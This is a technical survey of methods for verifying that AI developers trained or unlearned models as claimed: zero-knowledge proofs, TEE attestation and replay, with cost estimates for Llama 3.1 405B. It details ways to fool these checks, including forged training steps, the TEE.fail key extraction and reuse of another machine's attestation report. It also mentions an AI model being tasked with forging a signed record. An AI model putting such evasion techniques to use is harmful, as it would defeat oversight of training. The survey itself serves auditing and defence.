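Early proofs of training mostly covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. In 2023, Garg and colleagues built one using "MPC-in-the-head", in which the developer simulates several parties computing jointly and then reveals some of their records for inspection. Later systems exploit the structure of neural networks. According to Balan and colleagues, zkDL uses a GPU to prove a training step on 64 examples in under a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters.

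VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It trains only small adapters and keeps the base model frozen, so the model developer can commit to the base model once and reuse the commitment at every step. Its creators reported 122 to 249 seconds per step on an 80-gigabyte A100 GPU, depending on the model. Xia and colleagues timed it again in November 2026 on the same type of GPU with a slower connection to the computer.

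| Parameters | Tokens in the step | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 12 s |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 s | 13 s |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 47 s |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step with 2,048 tokens took about 11,100 times as long as running it. On one GPU, a fine-tuning run of 2,100 such steps would take under a minute without proofs and about six days with them.

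Chip makers design GPUs to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one step of the 7-billion-parameter model, these values add up to about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so VeriLoRA processes the layers one at a time to fit the step on one GPU.

Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step with 2,048 tokens, using two to four GPUs. But Xia and colleagues list the size of their model as unreported, so it is unclear whether their system is faster than VeriLoRA.

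Developers could save computation by committing to every step and proving only a random sample. Two older systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, work roughly this way, and Xia and colleagues suggest it for large models. But sampling brings back the main weakness of replay, because a single false step would probably go undetected.

Mistakes in the software can also undermine a proof. Xia and colleagues tested a version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs, and found that the check still passed after the model's weights were changed, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

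### Proving the result instead of the steps

A proof can also certify a property of the finished model instead of the training steps. zkLLMPoT, an October 2026 system that Xia and colleagues describe, proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation required does not depend on the length of the training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations that zkLLMPoT covers took 131 seconds for a 512-token test, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

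This approach could show exact unlearning for models with a single best solution. When fully trained, the one-weight model ends at the average of its records, which is 5.5 with all eight and 4.57 without G. A proof that the weight is optimal for the other seven records would therefore show that the model matches the result of full retraining without G, regardless of how the developer produced it.

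The proof would need to be very precise. If it showed only that the weight was within 1 of the best value, the original model, with a weight of 5.5, would pass too. Removing one record from a million usually moves the average by a tiny amount, so a model trained on that record might pass even with a tight tolerance.

A low loss on the retain set doesn't show which data a deep network was trained on, because many different solutions fit that set well. The original model was also trained on the retain set and may score as well on it as a retrained model would.

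Such a proof could be more useful for showing that a model does badly on questions about the forget set. The verifier would learn the committed model's score without seeing its weights. That would support claim 5, that the knowledge is absent, but only as much as an ordinary test with the same questions would.

### Masking data

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original dataset and commits to a mask that marks which records the training program should ignore. For the toy dataset, the mask starts as eight ones. To delete G, the seventh record, the developer changes the mask to 11111101 and retrains. The program multiplies each record's error by its bit, so G contributes nothing, and divides by seven instead of eight when averaging over the whole dataset. Every later mask keeps the zeros of the earlier ones, so a deleted record can't return.

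The mask hides which records the developer deleted and how many. It also keeps the structure of the constraints the same, which matters because Groth16, the proof system used in the tests, needs a trusted setup for each set of constraints. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup could forge proofs.

Masks can also apply to parts of a record. With one bit per pixel, a developer could remove a face from a photograph and keep the rest, although the program then treats the removed pixels as zeros, which may look black. Another version changes class labels, for instance to correct mislabelled images, but a later mask can undo the change.

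The masks added 1.6% to the number of constraints for a linear regression model with four inputs and 0.17% for a neural network with four hidden neurons. On a desktop computer, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.37 seconds for the regression model and 0.94 seconds for the neural network. Each proof was 192 bytes and took 0.2 seconds to check. The paper reports no time for a complete retraining run, and proving time in this system grows in proportion to the number of steps.

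With masking, the proof still uses the whole committed dataset, including the masked records, so the developer apparently has to keep the data it was asked to erase. In later rounds, the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues needs only hashes of the deleted records.

Wang and colleagues also try to prevent data forging. They criticise the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues for working only when each step uses the full dataset. This criticism does not apply to the 2025 version of that paper, which trains on one record at a time and takes its randomness from a fixed seed. But in that protocol the developer may run the setup, and could then try several seeds.

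In *zkUnlearner*, a verifiable random function chooses the minibatches. Its output looks random and comes with a proof that the developer computed it correctly with its registered key. With 1,024 records and minibatches of ten, a developer who could choose freely would have about 3.3 × 10²³ possible minibatches at every step, but with the function it can use only the 103 selected for each epoch. The rules must also fix the function's input in advance, because trying several inputs would have the same effect as trying several seeds.

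The proof shows that the rule was followed as written, including any mistakes in it. For example, the paper's formula picks a record by taking the remainder after dividing the random number by one less than the number of records, so it can never pick the last record in the list.

Choosing minibatches at random doesn't help when another record duplicates the deleted one, as B does if H's owner asks for deletion. Wang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove, before each update, whether any record in the minibatch has a gradient within a set distance of the deleted record's. This took 0.62 seconds for a minibatch of 50 records.

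They leave open what to do about the matches. Deleting B as well would remove a record whose owner may want it used, and people could abuse such a rule to get other people's data deleted. The comparison also requires the developer to keep the deleted record throughout retraining.

### Proving an approximate method on personal devices

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, consider a company that has distributed a model to phones, where each copy has since adapted to its user's private data. The company wants every copy to forget certain training examples, and each phone has to prove to the company that it carried out the unlearning.

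The company estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and sends the phones a mask that sets those weights to zero. In the experiments, the mask removed 4% of the weights in one type of layer. Each phone then adjusts its remaining weights to restore performance on its user's data.

The adjustment is the solution to a set of linear equations. Solving them takes a long calculation, but the proof only needs to show that the phone's answer satisfies the equations, that the masked weights are zero, and that the new model is the old one plus the adjustment.

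The main test used ViT-B/16, an image classifier, with a forget set of 33,600 images.

| Model on the device | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on the user's data |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| After the mask | 50.2% | 74.3% |
| After the adjustment | 50.2% | 80.9% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 50.1% | 81.0% |

The method closely matched retraining on these measures. On a 32-processor machine, generating the proof took two hours and 0.7 gigabytes of memory. The proof was about 400 megabytes and took ten minutes to check. Proving a full retraining would take an estimated 25 million hours, or nearly 3,000 years, though this figure is extrapolated from the time needed for small pieces of the computation.

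The two hours don't include the proof of how the phone's starting model was produced, which the method assumes already exists. The equations also depend on a matrix that describes how sensitive the model is to changes on the user's data. The phone commits to this matrix, but the proof doesn't cover how the phone computed it. A dishonest user who chose the matrix after seeing the mask could steer the remaining weights towards restoring what the mask removed. The phone should therefore have to commit to the matrix before it receives the mask.

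### Whether the dataset is complete and the procedure works

A proof that covers every step from a random start rules out unlisted records, which is a much stronger guarantee for claims 1 and 2 than replaying a sample. But the developer still decides what goes into the committed dataset. It could use the old model to write new training text that repeats what the model learned from the forget set, then list that text in the retain set, and the run would still satisfy every constraint.

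Balan and colleagues also found that current systems can't fully verify how developers turn raw documents into training data. A proof of fine-tuning, such as VeriLoRA's, doesn't cover the base model's training data.

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues acknowledge that a phone could keep a copy of its weights from before unlearning, so the company would need a further proof that new predictions come from the new model. Eisenhofer and colleagues likewise leave proving that the developer answers users with its latest model to separate proofs.

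If the proved procedure is retraining from scratch, the proof supports claim 4, that the forget set is absent from the chain. For an approximate method, the proof shows only that the developer ran the method, and Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues say that forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee. In *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge*, Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi (2025) used an earlier version of their method to try to make an image classifier forget birds. Its accuracy on birds fell from 93.7% to 59.5%, so a device could prove that it had followed the procedure exactly while its model still recognised most of the birds.

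## Logs signed by confidential-computing hardware

Confidential-computing hardware can sign a record of a training run with far less computation than a cryptographic proof needs. On recent GPUs in a single machine, it slows training by roughly a tenth. But the verifier has to trust the chips' manufacturers and know that nobody has tampered with the machine.

### How a chip vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the rest of the machine reading or changing its memory. Cloud customers use TEEs to run private work on other people's machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can hide a computation from the cloud provider and sign a statement that it ran the customer's code. This takes four steps:

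1. The processor reserves memory for the program and encrypts it with a key that the operating system never receives.
2. It hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. It signs a report containing the measurement. The signing key traces back to a secret inside the chip, and the manufacturer issues certificates for checking the signature.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected. It can also send a random number for the report to include, so that the developer can't reuse an old report.

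The verifier can do all this from another building or country, so the procedure is known as remote attestation.

Intel's older system, SGX, protects a single program in an area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. These systems cover only the main processor, but most training happens on GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, produces its own signed report, and encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs. The verifier then checks separate reports from the processor and the GPU.

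### An attested unlearning run

A basic report shows which program started, but not which data it read or which weights it produced. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even NVIDIA's H100 GPU has no built-in sealed log. The training program therefore has to log the data and weights itself, from inside the TEE.

In the toy run, the developer removes record G by restarting from the checkpoint at the end of segment 1, where the weight is 4.5 and m is −4. The program hashes this checkpoint, the settings and the list of remaining records, and checks that G's hash is not on the list. It then runs segments 2 to 4, checking each record it loads against the list, and hashes the final checkpoint, whose weight is 6.0. Reports have room for a short value that the program chooses. The program puts a hash of the whole log there, and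 the chip signs it together with the measurement.

The signature binds the output weights to the log, so if the developer releases a different model, its hash won't match. The verifier also compares the starting checkpoint's hash with the signed log of the original run, because an unlogged step before that point could have used G. The verifier doesn't need to see the records, since the program has already checked them.

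The verifier needs to read the program, because a measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. The chip would also sign the log of a program that had a bug or had another model's weights hidden inside it.

### The first design, on Intel SGX

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) is the first published design of this kind. It covers three ways a company could cheat someone who asks it to delete a record. The company could delete the record from a model that never learned it, fake the retraining, or retrain honestly but keep answering users with the old model.

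The design applies to SISA training, with its shards, slices and checkpoints. An SGX enclave in common use at the time had only about 94 megabytes of memory for applications, while the records in one shard of the test dataset took up 133. Weng and colleagues therefore keep the records and checkpoints outside the enclave, each with a code that reveals tampering. Inside, they keep two small structures that track which data went into which checkpoint:

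- A filter holds a 12-bit fingerprint of every record still in use. It takes 192 kilobytes.
- A list links each record to its location and each slice to the checkpoint trained on it. It also holds a secret random number for each checkpoint. It takes 2.85 megabytes.

To delete a record, the enclave removes the record's fingerprint and discards the random numbers of every checkpoint that the record influenced. The company may still have those checkpoints on disk, but the enclave will no longer accept them as starting points. The enclave then retrains the model from the last unaffected checkpoint.

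The enclave signs three kinds of statement. One covers the updated filter, another links the filter to the training program and the new model's hash, and the last links each prediction to the model that made it. The person who asked for deletion only has to check the final model, because the enclave has verified the earlier checkpoints. A second enclave can monitor later predictions for them.

Updating or querying the filter took less than 0.04 microseconds per record, compared with 6.3 to 12.6 for a Merkle tree. That test used 8-bit fingerprints, which raise the rate of false matches from about 0.3% to 4.1%. Saving and restoring checkpoints took negligible time compared with training. The tests used only one shard of 56,073 shopping records and a two-layer network, without a GPU.

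The design assumes that the enclave's programs have no bugs and that nobody steals its keys through side channels such as timing or patterns of memory use. It also does not cover copies of the data or the model, on the grounds that storing them costs money. This reason is weak because storing a copy of a model costs far less than training one.

### What protected GPUs cost in training

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

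| Training job | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Confidential computing slows training more than it slows running finished models, because GPUs have to exchange large amounts of data at every training step and encryption slows these exchanges. The arithmetic itself runs at almost full speed. Finished models lost about 1% to 3% of their speed with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with unmodified software.

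An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found far larger slowdowns in training where each GPU held a full copy of the model and shared its gradients with the others. With four GPUs, confidential computing made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, a step took 16 times as long on average, and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

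The slowdown grew so quickly because the GPUs pass gradients around a ring in small pieces, encrypting and decrypting each piece at every stop. If the model's gradients travel in k bundles among n GPUs, this takes 4 × k × (n − 1) cryptographic operations per step. For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, k was 142, which gives 1,704 operations. Using fewer, larger bundles reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

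These results probably overstate the overhead on current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software. Their GPT-2 runs also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the communication overhead. The B200 measurements used NVIDIA's own encrypted links and are a better guide to the overhead a developer would see today.

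Neither study measured training across several machines, which the largest models need. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on those CPUs to become a major bottleneck. A new standard for connecting devices securely could allow direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

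### A trusted processor that rechecks an ordinary GPU

Many GPUs have no trusted execution environment (TEE). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes using a protected processor to supervise an ordinary GPU. The design is meant to verify differentially private training, which caps each record's gradient and adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave it out.

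The processor holds the official copy of the weights, the optimizer state and the random seeds. At each step, the GPU computes and caps the gradients for the assigned minibatch and sends their average to the processor. The processor waits until it has the average before secretly selecting the step for a check with 10% probability. If the step is selected, the processor recomputes the average itself. It adds the noise and updates the weights without waiting for the check, but it issues no certificate until every check has passed.

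This gives random replay the secret draw it needs, protected by hardware instead of the scrambled code that Liu and Sharma relied on.

In single-GPU tests that fine-tuned the small language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa with differential privacy, the design added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. Running everything on the protected processor would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long, as estimated from a few timed steps. Training without differential privacy is usually faster, so the same checks could add a larger percentage to it.

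The processor and the GPU round differently, so the design still needs a tolerance. If a result differs by an unusual amount, the processor recomputes it in higher precision. It also adds up the small differences it accepts and stops the run when the total exceeds a limit. For GPT-2, a cheat who stays within the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing with a total deviation greater than that of about 9.5 fully forged steps.

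A developer's chance of being caught is 99.5% after forging 50 steps but 10% after forging one. Ge and colleagues accept this because 50 forged steps improved their models by less than one point on all but one task, where the gain was about 2.3 points. Their theorem shows that a worst-case attack, which uses the forged steps to expose one person's data, could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. They consider such an attack unlikely because it would do little to improve the model. But a verifier of unlearning needs to rule out even a few hidden steps on one person's records.

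A developer whose run fails could also start again. The processor can prevent this by storing a permanent record of the failure, but only if the developer can't restore an earlier copy of the processor's storage.

### Forged reports

Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a report about a run that never happened. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, disclosed in October 2025. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that records the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the recordings to extract the attestation key from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for programs running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any TEE, by presenting another computer's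 report as their own.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update.

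AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer to a different physical attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. It also places this flaw outside the threat model, but lists fixes released in December 2025. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA, too, excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks.

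Side channels matter less here than in cloud computing, because the developer already has the data that a TEE would normally hide. The signing keys are the important secret. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research that traced memory use in Intel's protected virtual machines, calls the techniques known and out of scope and recommends writing software whose timing reveals nothing. That doesn't stop a physical attack, which Chuang and colleagues used to extract signing keys from such software inside an AMD virtual machine.

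The vendors' exclusions don't cover every attack. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes one that uses the motherboard's start-up firmware to read protected memory and forge AMD's reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, so the attack breaks a protection AMD claims to offer.

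### Who holds the machine

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they expect servers to sit in guarded data centres. That suits a hospital that rents a server and trusts the provider to keep it physically secure. In an unlearning audit, however, the developer is the party that might cheat, and it may own the data centre. If so, it can open the machine, attach equipment, install its own operating system and take as long as it likes. The TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, according to an account that Schneier quotes.

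Guarding the training machines is not enough if the verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, because a developer could extract a key from one server elsewhere and use it to sign logs for the whole run. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some services have begun to adopt. Users can require evidence that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

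Renting machines from an independent cloud company would make a developer's logs more credible, as long as the company doesn't help the developer cheat. A developer that trains in its own buildings would need outside inspectors to seal or guard the machines. The verifier should also collect hashes of the log during training, because otherwise someone who steals the signing key years later could sign a fake log.

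### Attestation compared with replay

If the hardware is sound, attestation avoids several problems with replay. Nobody has to repeat the computation, so differences between GPUs don't matter and the verifier doesn't need a cluster. The verifier sees hashes instead of personal data or weights. A log of a run on protected GPUs also covers every step, including a single step on a forget set that random checks would probably miss. But the developer must set up attestation before training, since a chip can't attest to a run that already finished.

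Replay does not require trusting the developer's hardware, because the verifier can repeat the run on its own machines. Cryptographic proofs need no trusted hardware either. Eisenhofer and colleagues contrast them with the SGX design, which relies on Intel's enclave as well as on secure signatures and hashes.

Some verifiers may not trust the manufacturer at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival states could check each other's AI development. They think security features inside AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem. They call for openly vetted security designs and ways to check that a finished chip matches its design. They also propose separate sources of evidence, such as monitors on the network between chips.

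A verifier could also replay a few randomly chosen segments of an attested run. This would probably catch a developer who used a stolen key to invent the whole run, but a developer who trained honestly except for a single step, and forged the log for that step, would probably pass both the attestation check and the replay.

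## What checking a frontier-scale run would cost

Replay experiments have covered much smaller models than the ones regulators worry about most. Xia, Xu and Wang tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they replayed fine-tuning rather than pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Anyone estimating the cost of checking the largest models has to rely on small tests, engineering estimates and arithmetic.

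### A worked case: Llama 3.1 405B

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) uses Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, as its main example. According to the paper, training the model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The paper cites cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million. The calculations below use its round figures of $100 million for training, 100,000 training steps and $2 per GPU-hour.

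In a 16-bit format, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take 810 gigabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume takes about 5.7 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps.

The table shows the size and cost of storing the run at different levels of detail. The sizes are calculated, and the costs are scaled up from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate that storing 81 terabytes costs $50,000 a year.

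| What the developer keeps | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the latest 100 steps | 81 terabytes | $50,000 |
| A full checkpoint every 100 steps | 5.7 petabytes | $3.5 million |
| Weights from every step | 81 petabytes | $50 million |
| A full checkpoint from every step | 567 petabytes | $350 million |

With a full checkpoint every 100 steps, the run has 1,000 segments. Replaying 1% of them would cost about $1 million if the verifier's GPUs work as efficiently as the developer's. But that is only ten segments, and by the detection formula, checking ten gives a 10% chance of finding a false one when 1% are false. For the same $1 million, the verifier could replay 1,000 single steps and almost certainly find a false one if 1% were false, but the developer would have to save a checkpoint at every step. *OVIG* made the opposite trade-off, cutting its storage by a factor of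 about 2,000.

The developer could instead publish a hash of every step's checkpoint, keep only every hundredth checkpoint, and regenerate the others on demand. To regenerate the checkpoints for 1,000 randomly chosen steps, it would have to repeat about 37% of the run, at a cost of $37 million. The regenerated checkpoints would also have to match the originals exactly.

Replaying any part of the run takes at least 71 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold one checkpoint, and more to hold gradients and intermediate results. The $1 million would rent 128 GPUs for more than five months, or all 16,384 for about 30 hours. With ordinary software, an exact match may require all 16,384. The software behind *OPEN-1B* lets one machine replay the work of 48 GPUs, but its slowdown would add more than $400 million to the cost of a $100 million run.

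Even exact replay would raise false alarms at this scale, because hardware occasionally produces a wrong number without reporting an error. From published fault rates, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of about ten million GPU-hours. If these errors are spread over 100,000 steps, a verifier who replays 1,000 steps should expect between one and ten mismatches from an honest developer. A single mismatch looks the same as tampering, and it is an open question whether statistical tests can distinguish the two.

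### Keeping the data secret during a replay

Replaying 1% of this run would use an estimated 156 billion tokens of training data, and the verifier would also need the weights.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed a way for governments to check that large training runs follow rules. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and keep its hash. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for every hash they found. The two sides would then replay parts of the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both trust, with no outside connection. The inspectors would learn only whether the checks had passed.

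The snapshots help detect runs that a developer doesn't report, which replay alone can't do. Shavit calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that used at least twice a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. This assumes a snapshot roughly every ten days.

Checking the transcripts remained the harder part, and Shavit left finding a secure scheme for it to future work. Under Shavit's definition, a secure scheme accepts honest transcripts with high probability, and fooling it with a substantially different transcript takes at least a set amount of computation. As in Choi and colleagues' requirement, that amount may have to exceed the computation used in the original training. Shavit gives no total price for the proposal but notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

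Two later reviews found these problems still unsolved. Baker and colleagues list many tests that a verifier could combine with replay, such as checks that the data order is random and that the developer had no spare computing power for a forgery, but they say it is unclear which would be enough to rule out false transcripts. For secrecy, they suggest either confidential computing or a trusted cluster, where the verifier supplies and secures the computers and the developer controls what information leaves the building. They expect determined states to be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially.

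Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the shared computing infrastructure that replay needs "a tall order". They estimate that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of development, but argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. That would help enforce a limit on computing power but wouldn't show which data a model had learned from.

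Both reviews focus on agreements between states. A national regulator that can legally see a developer's data could own the replay cluster itself, and would only have to keep the data from leaking to others.

### A fingerprint of every step

Liu and Sharma avoid most of the storage by checking the run as it happens. After every training step, a program on the developer's machine records a short fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch. The program replays a random 1% of the steps immediately, while the data it needs is still in memory. The verifier later checks the signed record and doesn't have to replay any steps.

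To make the sketch, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix of random numbers and hashes the result. If a row has four weights and the narrow matrix has two columns, the sketch fixes two weighted sums of those four weights. Changing the row without changing either sum means altering at least three of the weights. With l columns, the minimum is l + 1 weights in every row that changes.

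The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Llama 3.1 405B is 200 times larger and was trained on about 8,000 times as many GPUs, so these measurements may not hold at that scale. If the same time overhead applied to a $100 million run, it would add at most $19 million.

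The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test results. When the program replays a step, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If someone altered a few dozen of the two billion weights without changing the sketch, the randomly chosen weight would almost never be one of them. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this by training a 100-million-parameter model to change its outputs while keeping the sketch the same. The sketch detected every attempt they report.

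The record also lets people check whether a particular text is absent from the training data, which bears directly on claim 4. For every batch, the program stores a hash of each passage of a fixed number of tokens. The verifier hashes a document's passages in the same way and searches for matches. The search would miss a reworded copy. It would also miss any text left off the list of training data, and replay would probably not detect a single unlisted step.

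All of this depends on the developer being unable to break the scrambled program that signs the record. Liu and Sharma tested the program only lightly. They had the AI model Kimi K3 try to forge a convincing record, and the model failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that they did not commission a full professional security audit. A company that spends $100 million on a training run could afford to have experts work for months on breaking the program.

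### Proofs of sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid trusting software on the developer's machine. According to them, Baker and colleagues put the overhead of existing cryptographic proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. Their design reduces this by proving only small samples of the computation:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
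2. At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model, and the developer publishes the hashes.
3. Devices on the network cables, called taps, hash the traffic between servers. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor owns and installs them.
4. The auditor picks a step and some positions in its results. The developer reruns the computation and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the values at those positions are correct and match the hashes.

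The taps provide evidence that the developer doesn't control. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs actually performed, so the developer doesn't need a separate fixed-point version of the run. Proving each multiplication and addition takes an estimated 90 constraints. At the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, proving every matrix product in a single step would cost about $3 billion. The auditor therefore checks 4,605 random entries of each product, which is practically certain to reveal an error affecting at least 1% of that product's entries.

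They suggest this mix of checks for a 100,000-step run. All the costs are estimates.

| What the proof covers | Number of checks | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A whole step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about a third of the cost of replaying 1% of the run. It applies only if the developer still has the weights for each step the auditor picks, and under this design the developer keeps them for only 100 steps. An auditor who follows the run live can choose steps within that window. If the auditor waited until training had ended and then picked the same number of steps at random, a developer with a checkpoint every 100 steps would have to repeat about 90% of the run to recover the weights. The data kept for those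 100 steps also doesn't include the optimizer state, which the auditor needs to check Adam's weight updates.

The estimate for a whole-step proof is probably too low as well, because it covers only 2,048 tokens. A run of this size with 100,000 steps would process about 156 million tokens per step. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all of those tokens, so checking one entry in full would take far more work than the estimate allows.

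Sampling within a step also makes small changes to the data hard to find. If a developer added an unlisted document of 2,048 tokens to one of these steps, it would affect about 0.0013% of the entries in the first layer's input. Even if the auditor picked that step, checking 4,605 random entries would find the document only about 6% of the time.

The method is better at detecting large violations than small ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 49 random checks of the input data would have a 99% chance of revealing a developer who used 10% more data than it declared. By the same formula, it would take about 4.6 million checks to have the same chance of revealing one extra document for every million declared. They estimate that enforcing a limit on total computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run, while guarding against every kind of cheating could take 500 to 1,000 whole-step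 proofs, costing $7 million to $14 million in total.

### The developer's overhead and what the design leaves out

Not counting the proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design to add 2% to 10% overhead to training. Most of this comes from making the GPUs deterministic. When they tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, training took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5% with better software than they had. Hashing in their prototype added 1.6% to 3.3%.

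They believe a working prototype is possible in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. This depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing such a proof for the backward pass of a full language model, the part of training that computes the gradients, which nobody has yet done. They aim to demonstrate this first on a model with one million parameters, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if that failed. Another problem is working out which bytes on the network cables correspond to which numbers in the model, since NVIDIA's communication software has no stable public format for them.

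The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as examples. For these models, the auditor would also have to check the router's choices, which depend on the data.

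The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because its data doesn't exist in advance. Checking a run spread over several data centres would require taps on links that different organisations control.

The taps also can't capture traffic inside each server. Developers of large models often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among the GPUs in one server, and these GPUs exchange partial results over internal links. Making those exchanges deterministic with NVIDIA's existing software reduced their speed by at least 64% for large messages. The 2% to 10% estimate doesn't include this slowdown, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that its effect on total training time would usually be small and that custom software could remove it.

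### Replaying a whole unlearning run

Approximate unlearning usually takes far fewer steps than pretraining. Suppose a developer runs unlearning on Llama 3.1 405B for 1,000 steps of one million tokens each. This takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/16,000 of the original training compute. At the same price per operation, replaying the whole unlearning run would cost about $6,400, and 128 GPUs could do it in roughly a day.

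At that price, the verifier can replay every step and has no reason to sample, which would risk missing a single dishonest step. If the arithmetic is deterministic, the developer needs to store only the starting and final checkpoints. Otherwise, the developer can save a checkpoint every 100 steps, which takes about 62 terabytes, and the verifier can restart from each one to keep the reproduction error small.

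Exact unlearning of pretraining data would still be expensive. Rolling back a $100 million run to remove one randomly placed record means repeating half the run on average, at a cost of about $50 million. Checking 1% of the repeated training would cost another $500,000.

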